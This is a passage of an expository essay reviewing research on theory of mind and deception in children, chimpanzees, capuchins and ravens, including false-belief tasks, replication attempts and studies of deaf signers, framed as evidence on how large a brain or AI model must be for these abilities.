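# Theory of mind and strategic deception in children, apes and birds as evidence on the minimum scale these abilities need

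## What do theory of mind, strategic deception and minimum scale mean?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states such as seeing, knowing, wanting and believing to others, and to use those states to predict what they will do. Children develop this ability as they grow, and at about four most can say where a person who is mistaken about a toy's location will look for it. In some experiments, chimpanzees and ravens behave as if they kept track of what a rival has seen, although ravens' brains are far smaller than ours. Many animals also mislead one another, sometimes in ways that look planned. Psychologists, biologists and philosophers have argued for almost fifty years about how to interpret these behaviours.

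Evidence from children, apes and birds bears on how large a brain or AI model must be to have theory of mind or deceive strategically. Answering that question requires definitions of both abilities, because each has weaker and stronger forms, and a definition of size, because brains and AI models have different parts.

### From one chimpanzee to a ladder of abilities

The term "theory of mind" goes back to Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have one. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because anyone who infers them can use them to predict behaviour. They showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee with years of laboratory training, thirty-second videotapes of a human actor failing to get at bananas that hung too high, lay outside the cage or lay behind a box. In one tape, the box was weighed down with cement blocks. The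 trainer paused each tape in its last five seconds, gave Sarah two photographs, one of which showed the solution, and left the room to avoid giving away the answer. She chose the solution in 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on the tape with the cement blocks.

Premack and Woodruff favoured the explanation that Sarah thought the actor wanted the bananas and knew how to reach them. They admitted that this experiment could not rule out two other explanations. Sarah might have completed a familiar sequence of events, or she might have picked what she would have done herself, without considering what the actor knew.

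Researchers have since divided the ability into parts, which can be ordered by how much the subject has to represent. The simplest is recognising that another individual sees something. *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates* (Heyes, 1998) gives the example of a chimpanzee called Al, who notices that it is daylight, that Bert's eyes are open and that nothing stands between Bert and a predator. If Al has a theory of mind, he also infers that Bert sees the predator, and this explains to him why Bert runs.

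The next level above seeing is knowledge-ignorance attribution, the ability to tell someone who knows a fact from someone who does not. Daniel Povinelli and colleagues tested chimpanzees for it in 1990. One trainer, the "knower", hid food in one of four containers while another, the "guesser", was out of the room. Both then pointed at a container. A subject who grasps that people know what they have seen should follow the knower. The subject doesn't need to understand false beliefs to do this, because the guesser only lacks information.

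A false-belief task is designed to require theory of mind. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, a review of such experiments, describes the best-known version. A child watches a doll called Sally put a marble in her basket and go for a walk. Another doll, Anne, moves the marble to her own box. The experimenter then asks where Sally will expect to find it. To answer "the basket", the child has to set aside where the marble really is.

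Beliefs about beliefs are the highest level. Premack and Woodruff's example was "Mary knows that John thinks he will win". They thought people become uncomfortable at about four such embeddings, and they would have been surprised if an ape came close to that.

The ladder ranks demands on the subject, but evolution or a growing child may not climb it one rung at a time, and a subject may stand between rungs. Stephen Butterfill and Ian Apperly have proposed a "minimal theory of mind", which Heyes (2014), in *Animal mindreading*, treats as the most promising account of what animals might have. A subject with a minimal theory of mind records where another agent last encountered an object and expects the agent to act as if the object were still there. That record would be enough to predict that Sally goes to the basket, but not to predict the behaviour of someone who believes in ghosts, because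 nobody can have encountered a thing that never existed. Butterfill and Apperly compare this with an animal that avoids rotten food by its smell, and so benefits from facts about toxicity without knowing any toxicology. This possibility matters for estimating how large a brain must be, because keeping such a record may take a much smaller brain than having a concept of belief.

### One false alarm, three kinds of deception

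Tufted capuchin monkeys normally reserve some calls for predators. Oesch (2016) reports in *Deception as a Derived Function of Language* that subordinate capuchins also give these calls when they compete with dominant monkeys over valuable food, and take the food while the others react. Oesch reports similar behaviour in two Amazonian birds, the white-winged shrike-tanager and the bluish-slate antshrike. The same call can be described in three ways, depending on what else is true of the caller.

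A false alarm call is functional deception if it misleads others to the caller's benefit, whatever mechanism produces it. To establish this, an observer needs to know that no predator was near, that the hearers responded as they would to a real alarm, and that the caller got food it would otherwise have missed. The observer does not need to know anything about the caller's mind, so an inherited tendency to call whenever a dominant animal crowds the caller would qualify.

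Tactical deception is a narrower term. *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception* (McNally and Jackson, 2013) uses the definition given by the primatologists Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten: an animal uses an act from its normal repertoire in a situation where another animal is likely to misread it, and gains by doing so. For the capuchin, the evidence would be that the same individual gives the call honestly when a predator does appear, and that its false calls cluster in situations that benefit the caller, with food worth contesting and a dominant monkey within earshot. Reward alone could teach this. A monkey that once called out of agitation, saw the others scatter and ate its fill might well call again. McNally and Jackson point out that animals can deceive without holding beliefs about the effects of their actions, and they expect deliberate deception to be very rare outside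 our species.

Strategic deception means deliberately causing a false belief in another in order to reach a goal. Here the observer must show that the call depends on what the hearer believes. Suppose a capuchin calls when the dominant has no view of the ground below, and keeps quiet when the dominant can see for itself that nothing is there. That would be a start. It would count for much more if the monkey got this right the first time, in an arrangement where no earlier reward could have taught it. (The words shift from author to author. Oesch, for one, uses "functional deception" for a manipulative sort of tactical deception.)

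Woodruff and Premack looked for strategic deception in a 1979 experiment that both of Heyes's reviews discuss. A chimpanzee saw which container held food. A trainer then came in and searched the container that the chimpanzee seemed to indicate. Trainers in green shared what they found, and trainers in white kept it. After 120 trials, all four chimpanzees reliably indicated the full container to the green trainer and an empty one to the white trainer. They may have meant to plant a false belief, or they may equally have learned that pointing at the empty container brings food when a white coat is in the room.

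### The behaviour-reading problem

Nearly all the animal research leaves it unclear whether the animals have theory of mind or are only behaviour-reading. Behaviour-reading means predicting what others will do from observable cues such as gaze and posture, using learned or inherited rules, without attributing any mental state to them. Povinelli and Vonk (2003) argue in *Chimpanzee minds* that the usual experiments cannot distinguish the two, however many controls the experimenters add.

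Their main example is a contest over food that Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello staged between chimpanzees. A subordinate watched someone hide food. In some trials a dominant chimpanzee watched too, and in others its door was shut. Subordinates went for the food more often when the dominant had not watched. The subordinate may have known that the dominant did not know where the food was. It may instead have followed a rule that a dominant will go after food if it was present and facing the food when someone hid it. In another version, the experimenters replaced the dominant that had watched with one that had not. The rule also covers this version, because the new dominant had not been present and facing the food.

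The difficulty is general because mental states are invisible. A subject can infer that a rival sees or knows something only from what it can observe, and those observations could support the same prediction directly. *Snipping or Editing?*, an essay on this debate, describes how the philosopher Elliott Sober represents the two explanations as chains. The mind-reading chain runs from the dominant's behaviour, through the subordinate's beliefs about that behaviour and then its beliefs about the dominant's mind, to the subordinate's own behaviour. The behaviour-reading chain is the same but leaves out the beliefs about the dominant's mind. The psychologist Josef Perner has written down a behavioural rule even for a false-belief task, in effect that people who saw an object go into one place, and did not see it moved, will go to that place.

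The knower and guesser experiment shows that this problem arises in practice. Two of the four chimpanzees learned to follow the knower. To check what they had learned, Povinelli and colleagues then kept both trainers in the room while a third person hid the food, and the guesser wore a paper bag over his head. The chimpanzees again favoured the knower over thirty trials, but they chose at chance in the first five. They seem to have learned first to follow the trainer who stayed in the room, and then to avoid the one with the bag. An animal that understood seeing should not have needed to learn the second rule.

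Heyes argues in her 2014 review that the simpler alternative to mind-reading need not even be a rule about behaviour. Adults count the dots on the walls of a pictured room more slowly when a human figure in the picture faces only some of them. An arrow in place of the figure slows them just as much, so a simple shift of attention can make people look as if they are registering someone else's view without trying.

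Some philosophers think the objection is too broad. Halina (2015), in *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals*, points out that it applies to any theory about unobservable things, since one can always drop the hidden cause and link the observations directly. She argues that psychologists should vary the circumstances, as other scientists do. If chimpanzees respond in the same way to a turned back, closed eyes and an opaque barrier, the common factor is that the other individual cannot see. She seems right that no experiment will exclude every conceivable rule, but her argument is weaker against particular rules that an animal has had every chance to learn, such as the one about the bag. The question remains unsettled. Halina reports a consensus that chimpanzees can read minds to some degree, whereas Heyes found nothing resembling a consensus on any animal, and Emery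 and Clayton (2016), in *An avian perspective on simulating other minds*, found little.

### Tests that draw on the subject's own experience

The most promising solution is to remove any visible sign of whether someone can see. In 1998 Heyes proposed a test with two pairs of goggles that look the same from the outside except for the colour of their rims. A chimpanzee tries on each pair and finds that it can see through only one. Later, two trainers wear the goggles while someone hides food, and the chimpanzee must decide whose pointing to trust. Povinelli and Vonk describe a version with a red bucket and a blue one. They require that the cue be arbitrary and that the subject has never watched others behave while wearing the buckets. A chimpanzee that passes has had no chance to learn how others act in a red bucket, so it knows only how each bucket affected its own sight.

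Several groups have since run such tests, which Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues review in *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* (2024). Eighteen-month-old infants who had worn a blindfold that was secretly see-through followed a blindfolded adult's gaze more than infants who had worn an ordinary one. Results for chimpanzees were mixed. Their own experience with trick masks did not affect whether they followed a person's gaze, but they preferred to steal from under a lid that was opaque from the experimenter's side. In *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (2019), Kano and colleagues used the method in a false-belief test and concluded that apes drew on their own past perception. Lonardo and colleagues themselves tested 92 pet dogs with a transparent and an opaque screen inside coloured tunnels. The dogs remembered which screen was which but did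 not use this to work out what the experimenter could see.

A sceptic can still explain a pass by a learned rule. The chimpanzee might have learned that it cannot find or reach things while wearing the red bucket, and expect others to fail in the same way, without any notion of seeing. But this explanation is more strained than "avoid the one with the bag", and it already requires the animal to use itself as a model for others. A pass on such a test is therefore better evidence than any number of passes on tests where gaze is visible.

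### What "scale" measures

Scale here means the size of a system. The natural units for measuring a brain are neurons, the cells that pass signals to one another, and synapses, the junctions between them, whose strength changes with learning. Researchers often use cruder measures. McNally and Jackson, for example, compared primate species by the volume of the neocortex, the layered outer part of a mammal's brain, and by its ratio to the rest of the brain. These measures don't work for a raven, which has no layered neocortex. A fairer measure for comparing birds with mammals is the number of neurons in the pallium, the part of the forebrain that includes the mammalian cortex and its counterpart in birds.

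A current AI model is a very long series of multiplications and additions that turns an input, such as a stretch of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers in that calculation, and they start out random. During training, a program feeds in an example, measures how far the output is from the right one, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this many times, across trillions of words for the largest models.

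Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, each a multiplication or addition). A rule of thumb for the common type of language model is six operations per parameter for every word or word-fragment of training text. A model with one billion parameters trained on one trillion fragments would therefore need about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. Training it on ten times as much text would take ten times the compute, but the model's size, measured in parameters, would stay the same.

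Synapses are the closest thing in a brain to a neural network's parameters, since both set the strength of connections and change with learning, but they correspond only loosely. Converting a brain's activity into arithmetic operations requires further assumptions, and estimates differ widely depending on which are made. Training compute has no clean counterpart in animals, because a raven is shaped partly by its own life and partly by the long selection of its ancestors.

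### What one small brain can prove

If a raven passes a sound test of some ability, its number of neurons is enough for that ability, even if larger animals fail the test. The minimum scale is therefore at or below the raven's neuron count. It may be far below, because the raven also uses its brain to fly, find food and remember its neighbours, so only some of its neurons can be used for the tested ability.

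The proof covers only the ability that the test isolates. If the raven succeeded by following a rule about who was in view, the result shows that its brain is large enough for that rule, but not that it is large enough to understand false belief. For some purposes, knowing about the rule is enough. A person who fears being misled by a machine has reason to care whether it can mislead them, whether or not it has a concept of belief.

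Failures carry much less weight, because a capable subject can fail for many reasons. When Povinelli and Timothy Eddy let chimpanzees beg from one of two people in 1996, the animals were largely indifferent to which person could see. According to Halina, other researchers noticed that the chimpanzees had needed hundreds of trials to learn that they had to choose between two people. When tested with one person at a time and no training, chimpanzees proved more sensitive to whether the person could see them. Their brains were no larger in the later tests, so brain size does not explain the earlier failure. The dogs' failure with the tunnels does not set a lower limit on scale either.

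A success also doesn't show that size alone is enough. Every animal that passes has a history of training pressure, meaning whatever rewards or selects for an ability. In a child this is experience and teaching, in a species it is natural selection, and in an AI model it is the training objective. A raven's success shows that its number of neurons is enough for an animal with a raven's ancestry and a youth spent among competitors for food. With a different history, the same number might not produce the ability. An AI model, for example, has all its parameters before training begins, but at that point it can do nothing useful.

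## When do children understand that a belief can be false?

Children give the clearest record of when theory of mind appears, because researchers can question them in words. When asked what a person with a false belief will do, children who have just turned three mostly answer wrongly, and five-year-olds mostly answer correctly. Some psychologists think children already understand false beliefs in their second year but that spoken questions fail to reveal it. This disagreement matters for estimating what the ability requires, because a fifteen-month-old has had little experience and hardly speaks.

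### The Maxi task

The Sally and Anne story is a variant of one that Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published in 1983. In the original, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a kitchen cupboard, and his mother moves it to a drawer while he is out playing. When the experimenter asks where Maxi will look for it, younger children typically say the drawer.

A child might give that answer because they lost track of the story, so experimenters ask control questions such as "Where is the chocolate really?" and "Where did Maxi put his chocolate?" A child who answers both correctly but still says Maxi will look in the drawer has followed the events but has not grasped that Maxi missed one of them.

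Wimmer and Perner told two stories of this kind to children aged three to nine and counted how many chose the original place in both. According to PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, an entry in an online catalogue of proposed evolved adaptations, none of the three- to four-year-olds passed, compared with 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds. Forgetting the original place accounted for only about a fifth of the four- to six-year-olds' wrong answers.

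In the next part of the stories, the character wanted either to tell a friend where the object was or to mislead a rival. Because he was mistaken about its location, he would send the friend to the wrong place and accidentally send the rival to the right one. Children who had correctly predicted where he would search also correctly predicted where he would send the other person 85% of the time, whatever their age.

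### Half of children pass at 44 months

By the late 1990s, the many versions of the false-belief task had produced such different results that some researchers doubted there was any sharp change with age. *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) pooled results from 77 reports, which covered 178 studies and 591 conditions. Each condition was one group of children who took one version of the task. The main analysis used 362 conditions that asked about another person's belief, covered a narrow range of ages and had more than 80% of the children passing the control questions.

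At 30 months, more than 80% of answers were wrong. At 44 months half were right, and by 56 months about three quarters were. Nearly all the conditions offered two possible answers, so a child who guessed would be right half the time. Children did significantly worse than that up to 41 months, and significantly better from 48 months. The youngest children therefore consistently expected Maxi to go where the chocolate was, rather than being confused or guessing.

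Children did equally well whether Maxi was a doll, a drawing or a real person, and whether the experimenter asked where he would look, what he would think or what he would say. Young children also misjudge their own past beliefs about as often as they misjudge someone else's. In another common version of the task, a child sees a crayon box, says that it holds crayons, and opens it to find candies. Asked what they had thought before opening it, young children tend to say candies. A rule about where people search for things could not explain both kinds of mistake.

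Some changes did help:

- telling the child that someone moved the object to trick Maxi
- having the child help to move it
- stating Maxi's belief outright or showing it in a picture
- removing the object altogether, for example by having someone eat the chocolate

Each of these changes would raise a group from 50% correct to between 66% and 68%. On the age trend that Wellman and colleagues fitted, children gain about that much in seven to nine months. Pass rates also differed by country. At the age when half of American children pass, the model predicts that 69% of Australian children and 40% of Japanese children will pass. But the rise with age was the same everywhere, including among Baka hunter-gatherer children in Africa and Quechua-speaking children in Peru.

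The helpful changes raised performance by a similar amount at every age. If young children understood false beliefs but found the task too demanding, easier versions should have helped them more than they helped older children and lifted them above chance. Even with the trick, the stated belief and the missing object combined, children were reliably above chance only from 40 months. This is good evidence that the failures were not caused by one awkward feature of the original story. It is weaker evidence against explanations based on demands that all the versions share, such as understanding a question and choosing an answer.

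Two-choice tasks have another weakness, which may make four too young an age. Medical Xpress' *Children do not understand concept of others having false beliefs* (2021) describes research in which Maxi's chocolate could be in a blue, a red or a green box, and children did not pass reliably until they were six or seven. A younger child might reason that Maxi did not see the move, so he doesn't know where the chocolate is and will get it wrong. This reasoning leads to the correct answer when there are two boxes, but when there are three, two of them are wrong and the child has no reason to prefer the one where Maxi left the chocolate. The meta-analysis cannot settle this, because 98% of its conditions offered only two options. Some four-year-olds who pass may therefore be attributing ignorance to Maxi and expecting ignorant people to make mistakes, without representing a false belief.

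### The claim that infants pass

Researchers needed a test without a spoken question to find out whether the question was hiding an earlier ability. *Do 15-Month-Old Infants Understand False Beliefs?* (Onishi and Baillargeon, 2005) used the violation-of-expectation method, which relies on infants looking longer at events that surprise them. According to a University of Illinois press release, the 56 infants sat on a parent's lap facing an actor, a toy watermelon slice, a green box and a yellow box. The actor played with the slice, hid it in the green box and on later trials reached into that box. The slice then moved to the yellow box, either while she was there or while she was away.

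The infants' reactions depended on what the woman had seen, according to the University of Illinois' *Bright Babies* (2005). If she had missed the toy's move to the yellow box, they looked longer when she searched there. If she had seen the move, they looked longer when she searched the green box. Onishi and Baillargeon concluded that infants expect people to act on their beliefs, whether true or false.

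Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007), in *Action Anticipation Through Attribution of False Belief by 2-Year-Olds*, instead used an eye-tracker to measure anticipatory looking, which is where a child looks just before something happens. Their films showed a woman behind a panel with two windows, each above a closed box. A bear puppet put a ball in one of the boxes. The windows lit up, a chime sounded, and the woman reached through the window above the ball. After two such demonstrations, a child who had understood this sequence should look at the correct window as soon as the chime sounded.

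The test came in two versions. In one, the woman watched the puppet move the ball from the left box to the right one, then turned away at the sound of a telephone while the puppet took the ball away, so she should reach to the right. In the other, she turned away before the puppet moved the ball, so she should reach to the left. The ball was gone by the end of both versions, so its real position could not attract the child's gaze. A child who simply looked at the ball's last resting place would be right in the first version and wrong in the second. Southgate, Senju and Csibra tested 36 two-year-olds but analysed only the 20 who had looked at the correct window in the second demonstration. Most of the 20 looked at the correct window in the test. Other researchers have since used the method with adults, autistic people and apes.

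### Do the infant results replicate?

Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, showed the original films, changed only by replacing the telephone with a bell, to 160 two-year-olds in Copenhagen and Budapest. Southgate and Csibra took part in the study. Of the 90 children left after exclusions for procedural errors, inattention and missing looks, only 49 looked at the correct window in the second demonstration, which involves no false belief. In the test, 22 of those 49 were correct, which is no better than guessing.

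Kampis and colleagues suspected that the original study had the same weakness. In 2007, 20 of 31 children looked at the correct window in the second demonstration, and guessing would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in seven. They concluded that the 2007 result should no longer count as evidence that two-year-olds attribute false beliefs. They also warned against concluding that two-year-olds cannot do so, because a child's gaze is no evidence either way if it does not anticipate even a simple reach.

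Other attempts had similar results. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, tested 48 two- to three-year-olds, could analyse 20 of them, and did not find the effect. They also failed to find it in a preregistered study of 78 two-year-olds. They did find it in 115 adults, although many participants of every age failed to anticipate the action in the demonstrations. Zimmer (2025), in *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development*, cites a 2018 count by Kulke and Rakoczy of 65 published and unpublished replications, 36 of which used anticipatory looking. Failures and partial successes together outnumbered full successes for every method. Kulke and Rakoczy did not formally estimate the size of the effects.

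Looking-time studies have a somewhat better record. In *Fourteen- to Eighteen-Month-Old Infants Use Explicit Linguistic Information* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2019), one actor didn't see a ball being moved, and another then told her, "The ball is in the cup!" Infants looked longer if she still searched the ball's old location. *Longer looking to agent with false belief* (Hirshkowitz and Rutherford, 2021) found signs of sensitivity to false belief at seven months but not at six. However, attempts to reproduce looking-time findings with modified designs have mostly failed, according to *Do young children track other's beliefs, or merely their perceptual access?* (Barone, Wenzel and colleagues, 2022).

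Even a reliable looking-time result can be hard to interpret. In *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals*, Burnside, Neumann and Poulin-Dubois (2020) replaced the actor before the search with someone who had seen nothing. Sixteen-month-olds looked as if they expected the newcomer to share the first actor's belief, which is hard to explain if they understood that beliefs belong to particular people. The infants may instead have linked the object to a place, or have been drawn to whatever the actor attended to. *Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks* examines the second possibility.

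Barone and colleagues tested whether young children track beliefs or only what someone has seen. A hungry toy bear lived in a house with two slides, each leading to a box, and 81 children aged about three or four had to hold a sieve under the slide they expected her to take. Another puppet moved her food from one box to the other. In one condition the bear saw everything, in another she saw where the food was first placed but missed the move, and in the third she saw neither the food being placed nor the move. When the bear had seen everything, 77% of children looked first towards the box with the food. When she had a false belief, 43% did, and when she was ignorant, 51% did. Neither of these two figures differs from chance. The children had noticed whether the bear was informed, but most of their looks and actions did not distinguish a bear with a false belief from one with no belief.

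### ManyBabies 2

A single laboratory can test only a limited number of toddlers, so researchers on both sides of the dispute, including Renée Baillargeon, pooled their efforts in a project called ManyBabies 2. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025), a preprint, reports the results. The researchers deliberately asked a more basic question than Southgate's, which was whether toddlers' eye movements show that they distinguish someone who knows from someone who doesn't. If they don't, researchers cannot use the same films to find out whether toddlers understand false belief.

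The films show one character chasing another. The chased character runs into an opaque tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y, comes out of one of its two lower ends and hides in the box there. The chaser follows through the tunnel, and while it is out of sight the researchers record which exit the viewer watches. In the test, the chased character moves from the first box to the one at the other exit. The chaser either sees all of this, or leaves after the chased character enters the tunnel and returns only when that character is in the second box.

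The 703 adults in the final sample looked at the exits differently depending on what the chaser knew. The 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not show the predicted difference, although toddlers in pilot studies had correctly anticipated the chaser's path when nothing was hidden from it. The chaser never holds a false belief in these films, so the study neither confirms nor refutes the infant false-belief findings. But even with a large sample and films designed to hold toddlers' attention, it did not detect toddlers distinguishing knowledge from ignorance. Toddlers may be sensitive to knowledge in other settings. In a different looking task, Zimmer found that 27-month-olds told the words "know" and "think" apart and preferred the more certain speaker.

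An infant may look longer out of surprise, interest, confusion or preference, as McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) point out in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, a review of ten years of ManyBabies projects. Testing thousands of infants gives a more precise average looking time, but researchers still have to decide which of these it reflects.

### Explaining the gap

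Baillargeon and others defend the early-competence position, which is that infants already understand false beliefs but the standard task hides this. To answer correctly, a child must understand the question, suppress what it knows about the chocolate and choose between two places. A 2016 experiment by Wang and Leslie, which Kampis and colleagues describe, supports part of this position. Young children and adults both correctly anticipated an agent's action with their eye movements when the object had left the scene. When the object was still there, neither group did, although adults surely know what a mistaken person will do. Eye movements can therefore fail to show understanding that people have. This makes the failed replications less damaging to the early-competence position, but it also weakens the positive results, because a measure that misses what adults know is poor evidence of what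 infants know.

Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill propose that people have two systems. One develops early, is fast and automatic, and amounts to a minimal theory of mind. The other develops at about four and represents beliefs as beliefs. This would explain why children sometimes look at the right place but give the wrong answer. In a 1994 study by Clements and Perner, a mouse wrongly thought that his cheese was still in its old place. Most young three-year-olds looked at the exit he would use to go there, then named the other one when asked. The proposal also fits the results of Barone and colleagues, who found that children's looks and actions were related to each other but mostly not to their answers on the standard task. But the early system should keep working throughout life, and several attempts to find it in adults have failed. The bear experiment suggests that the early system,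 if it exists, may record only who has seen what.

According to the third view, which Wellman and colleagues support, at about four children acquire the concept that a person can represent the world wrongly. The evidence favours this view, but supports some parts of it better than others. There is strong evidence that something substantial changes between about three and a half and four and a half. The change appears in hundreds of conditions and in every country tested, and no simplification of the task removes it. The three-box result leaves open whether children acquire the full concept then or a couple of years later. The claim that infants lack any grasp of false belief is much less secure, because most of the evidence for it comes from failures on tests that may not work.

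## Does the change around age four come from brain growth or from experience?

Between the ages of three and a half and four and a half, a child's brain matures and the child gains another year of talk, play and quarrels. Either could produce an understanding of false belief. If brain growth does, the ability may need a brain of a certain size or maturity, but if experience does, a child can have a big enough brain for years and still lack the ability.

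An experiment to separate the effects of brain growth and experience would have to withhold conversation from some children, which would be unethical. But some deaf children grow up in similar conditions. Most deaf children have hearing parents who cannot sign, and some deaf people reach adulthood without ever sharing a language with anybody. Their brains grow to full size even though they get much less conversation than other people.

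### How the brain changes between three and five

A threshold in brain size is unlikely to explain the change around age four, because the brain grows little at this age. By the usual estimates, a child's brain has about 80% of its adult volume at two and about 90% at five. Nearly all the neurons of the cortex are present at birth. Children in the 2001 meta-analysis went from mostly wrong to mostly right answers over two years, during which the brain gains less than a tenth of its adult volume.

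A better candidate is white matter, the fibres that connect distant brain regions, which goes on maturing into adulthood. *White matter maturation is associated with the emergence of Theory of Mind* (Grosse Wiesmann, Schreiber and colleagues, 2017) reports brain scans of 17 children aged three to three and a half and 26 aged four to four and a half. The scans measured how strongly the movement of water in the tissue follows a single direction, which increases as fibres grow and gain insulation. On the same day, the children answered six questions about false beliefs, in versions of the Maxi and crayon-box tasks. The three-year-olds got 8% right on average and the four-year-olds 65%.

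Children with higher scores had more mature white matter in eight places, most of them near regions that adults use when they think about beliefs. The correlations were moderate, at about 0.4. Five of the eight remained when Grosse Wiesmann and colleagues controlled for language and for executive function, which includes resisting impulses and switching rules. Scores also rose with the strength of the arcuate fascicle, a fibre bundle that links the temporal and frontal lobes. This relationship did not depend on age, so general improvement with age cannot explain it.

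The study still doesn't show that maturing fibres cause the understanding. Age and white matter jointly accounted for only 4 to 10% of the variation in scores after controlling for the other measures. Each child was scanned only once, so the study can't show whether the white matter or the understanding changed first, and Grosse Wiesmann and colleagues call for research that follows the same children over time. Learning can also change white matter, so a year of conversation about what people think might cause these fibres to mature.

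The brain also does not seem to reorganise suddenly when children start to pass false-belief tasks. Richardson, Lisandrelli and colleagues (2018), in *Development of the social brain from age three to twelve years*, scanned 122 children while they watched a short film about characters who feel pain and have beliefs and wishes. By age three, the network that responds to other people's mental states was already distinct from the one that responds to their bodily pain. Both networks became more specialised throughout childhood, with no abrupt change when children began to pass the tasks.

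### Deaf children with and without signing parents

At least 90% of deaf children have hearing parents, who very rarely already know a sign language (Begby 2023, *Theory of mind deficits in language delayed deaf subjects*). Deaf children whose parents sign, by contrast, grow up in full conversation. Comparing the two groups therefore varies early exposure to conversation while holding deafness constant.

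*Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* (Meristo and Surian, 2025) reviews thirty years of such comparisons. In the first, published in 1995, Candida Peterson and Michael Siegal tested 26 deaf Australian children with normal non-verbal intelligence and an average age of ten and a half. Only 35% passed two versions of the Sally and Anne task. Only two children had signing parents, and both did well. Peterson and Siegal then ran a larger study with three false-belief tasks and grouped the children by the language used at home.

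| Group | Children | Average age | Tasks passed (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaf, hearing parents, learned to sign late | 34 | 9 years 4 months | 1.44 |
| Deaf, a fluent signer at home | 11 | 10 years 3 months | 2.73 |
| Moderate to severe hearing loss, spoken language | 14 | 9 years 2 months | 2.21 |
| Hearing preschoolers | 21 | 4 years 6 months | 2.52 |

The late signers did worse than hearing children half their age, despite nearly five more years of brain growth. The deaf children with a signer at home did as well as the hearing ones, so deafness itself is not the cause. The three deaf groups did not differ in age, non-verbal intelligence or teachers' ratings of their language. The similar language ratings would suggest that early conversation matters beyond general language skill, but the ratings used coarse one-to-five scales and may have missed a real gap in language.

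Smaller differences in input also seem to matter. In a Dutch study that Meristo and Surian describe, children with moderate hearing loss scored 0.44 out of 1 on a false-belief task at an average age of four years and nine months, compared with 0.63 for hearing children of the same age. In Estonia, native signers matched hearing children on a range of theory-of-mind tests if their schools taught in both sign and speech, but not if their schools relied on speech and lipreading. These children were about twelve, so the input at school still made a difference long after the age when most children first pass such tests.

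### Adults who learned the words for thinking

In the late 1970s, a school for special education in Managua, Nicaragua, brought together deaf children who had no common language. They began to create one, now called Nicaraguan Sign Language, and the children who arrived later learned it from them and made it richer. This gives researchers a rare chance to study adults whose language is poorer than that of people ten years younger.

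Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding*, compared adults from the first group with adolescents and young adults who had joined later. In 2001 they asked everyone to describe short videos, to see who used signs such as "think" and "know". They also gave everyone a false-belief task that needed few words. According to Scientific American, the task told a story like Maxi's in pictures, and the participant chose the last picture.

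According to Tager-Flusberg (2011), in *False-belief tasks are distinct from theory of mind*, only people who used signs for thinking and knowing passed the false-belief task, and all of them were in the younger group. If brain maturation or years of social life were enough, the older group should have done better.

Two years later, Pyers and Senghas retested most of the same people. Members of the first group had since mixed with younger signers and learned mental-state signs, and those whose language had developed now did better on the false-belief task. This is the most telling result in the section because the same people improved long after their brains had stopped growing. Tager-Flusberg calls it conclusive evidence that language plays a causal role, but that seems too strong. The group was small, its members had seen the task before, and someone who is starting to think more about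 beliefs may learn the signs for them sooner.

It is also unclear how far the improvement went. Tager-Flusberg writes that many of the first group eventually passed, but according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Social Mind*, only "some" improved. Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, report that the gains did not extend to every kind of false-belief task, because five members of the first group had not improved on a different test they had taken about ten years earlier.

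In *Nicaraguan Sign Language and Theory of Mind*, Morgan and Kegl tested 22 deaf people aged 7 to 39 and also found that those who had learned to sign early did better on false-belief tasks than those who had learned late.

### Samoa and Vanuatu

Hearing children with a full language also pass false-belief tests at different ages, and the differences are larger than those the meta-analysis found between the countries it covered. *Understanding others' preferences* (Kaminski, Stengelin and colleagues, 2024) summarises several studies in which Samoan children did not attribute false beliefs until adolescence. Children in Vanuatu and Tonga were similarly late. In these Pacific societies it is bad manners to speculate about what others think or feel, a norm that anthropologists call the opacity of mind. Children there may hear little talk about beliefs and get little practice guessing about them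 aloud.

Kaminski and colleagues point out that nobody has shown that the norm causes the delay. The tests may cause part of it. An unfamiliar adult asks the child questions about an invented character, even though the adult already knows the answers. German or American children are used to this from nursery school, but many others are not. When Tara Callaghan and colleagues used a more interactive procedure in five societies, including Samoa, children began to pass at about the same age in all of them. Most six-year-old Hai‖om children in Namibia, whose families were traditionally semi-nomadic hunter-gatherers, failed a spoken false-belief task, but at the same age they readily distrusted a child competing with them for a reward and trusted one cooperating with them.

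In their own experiment, Kaminski and colleagues had an adult choose one of two foods out of sight of a child, who then had to work out which was left. The 71 children, aged 5 to 11 and from Germany, Samoa and Namibia, took the adult's tastes into account in all three places. The task tests whether children understand desires rather than false beliefs, but the result fits the idea that much of the difference between societies comes from the tests used. The Pacific results are therefore weaker evidence than the studies of deaf people that experience builds the understanding of false belief. They do show that children with normal brains can still get the standard question wrong at four, or even at eight.

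### Training children on sentences

If language is the missing input, supplying some of it should help. Jill and Peter de Villiers have argued for years that sentences with complements matter most. "Miriam said that she baked the bread" can be true even if Miriam never baked anything, because the complement, "that she baked the bread", only has to match what she said. "Miriam relaxed after she baked the bread" is true only if she did bake it. A complement after "thinks" can state a false belief exactly, which a picture or a single word cannot do.

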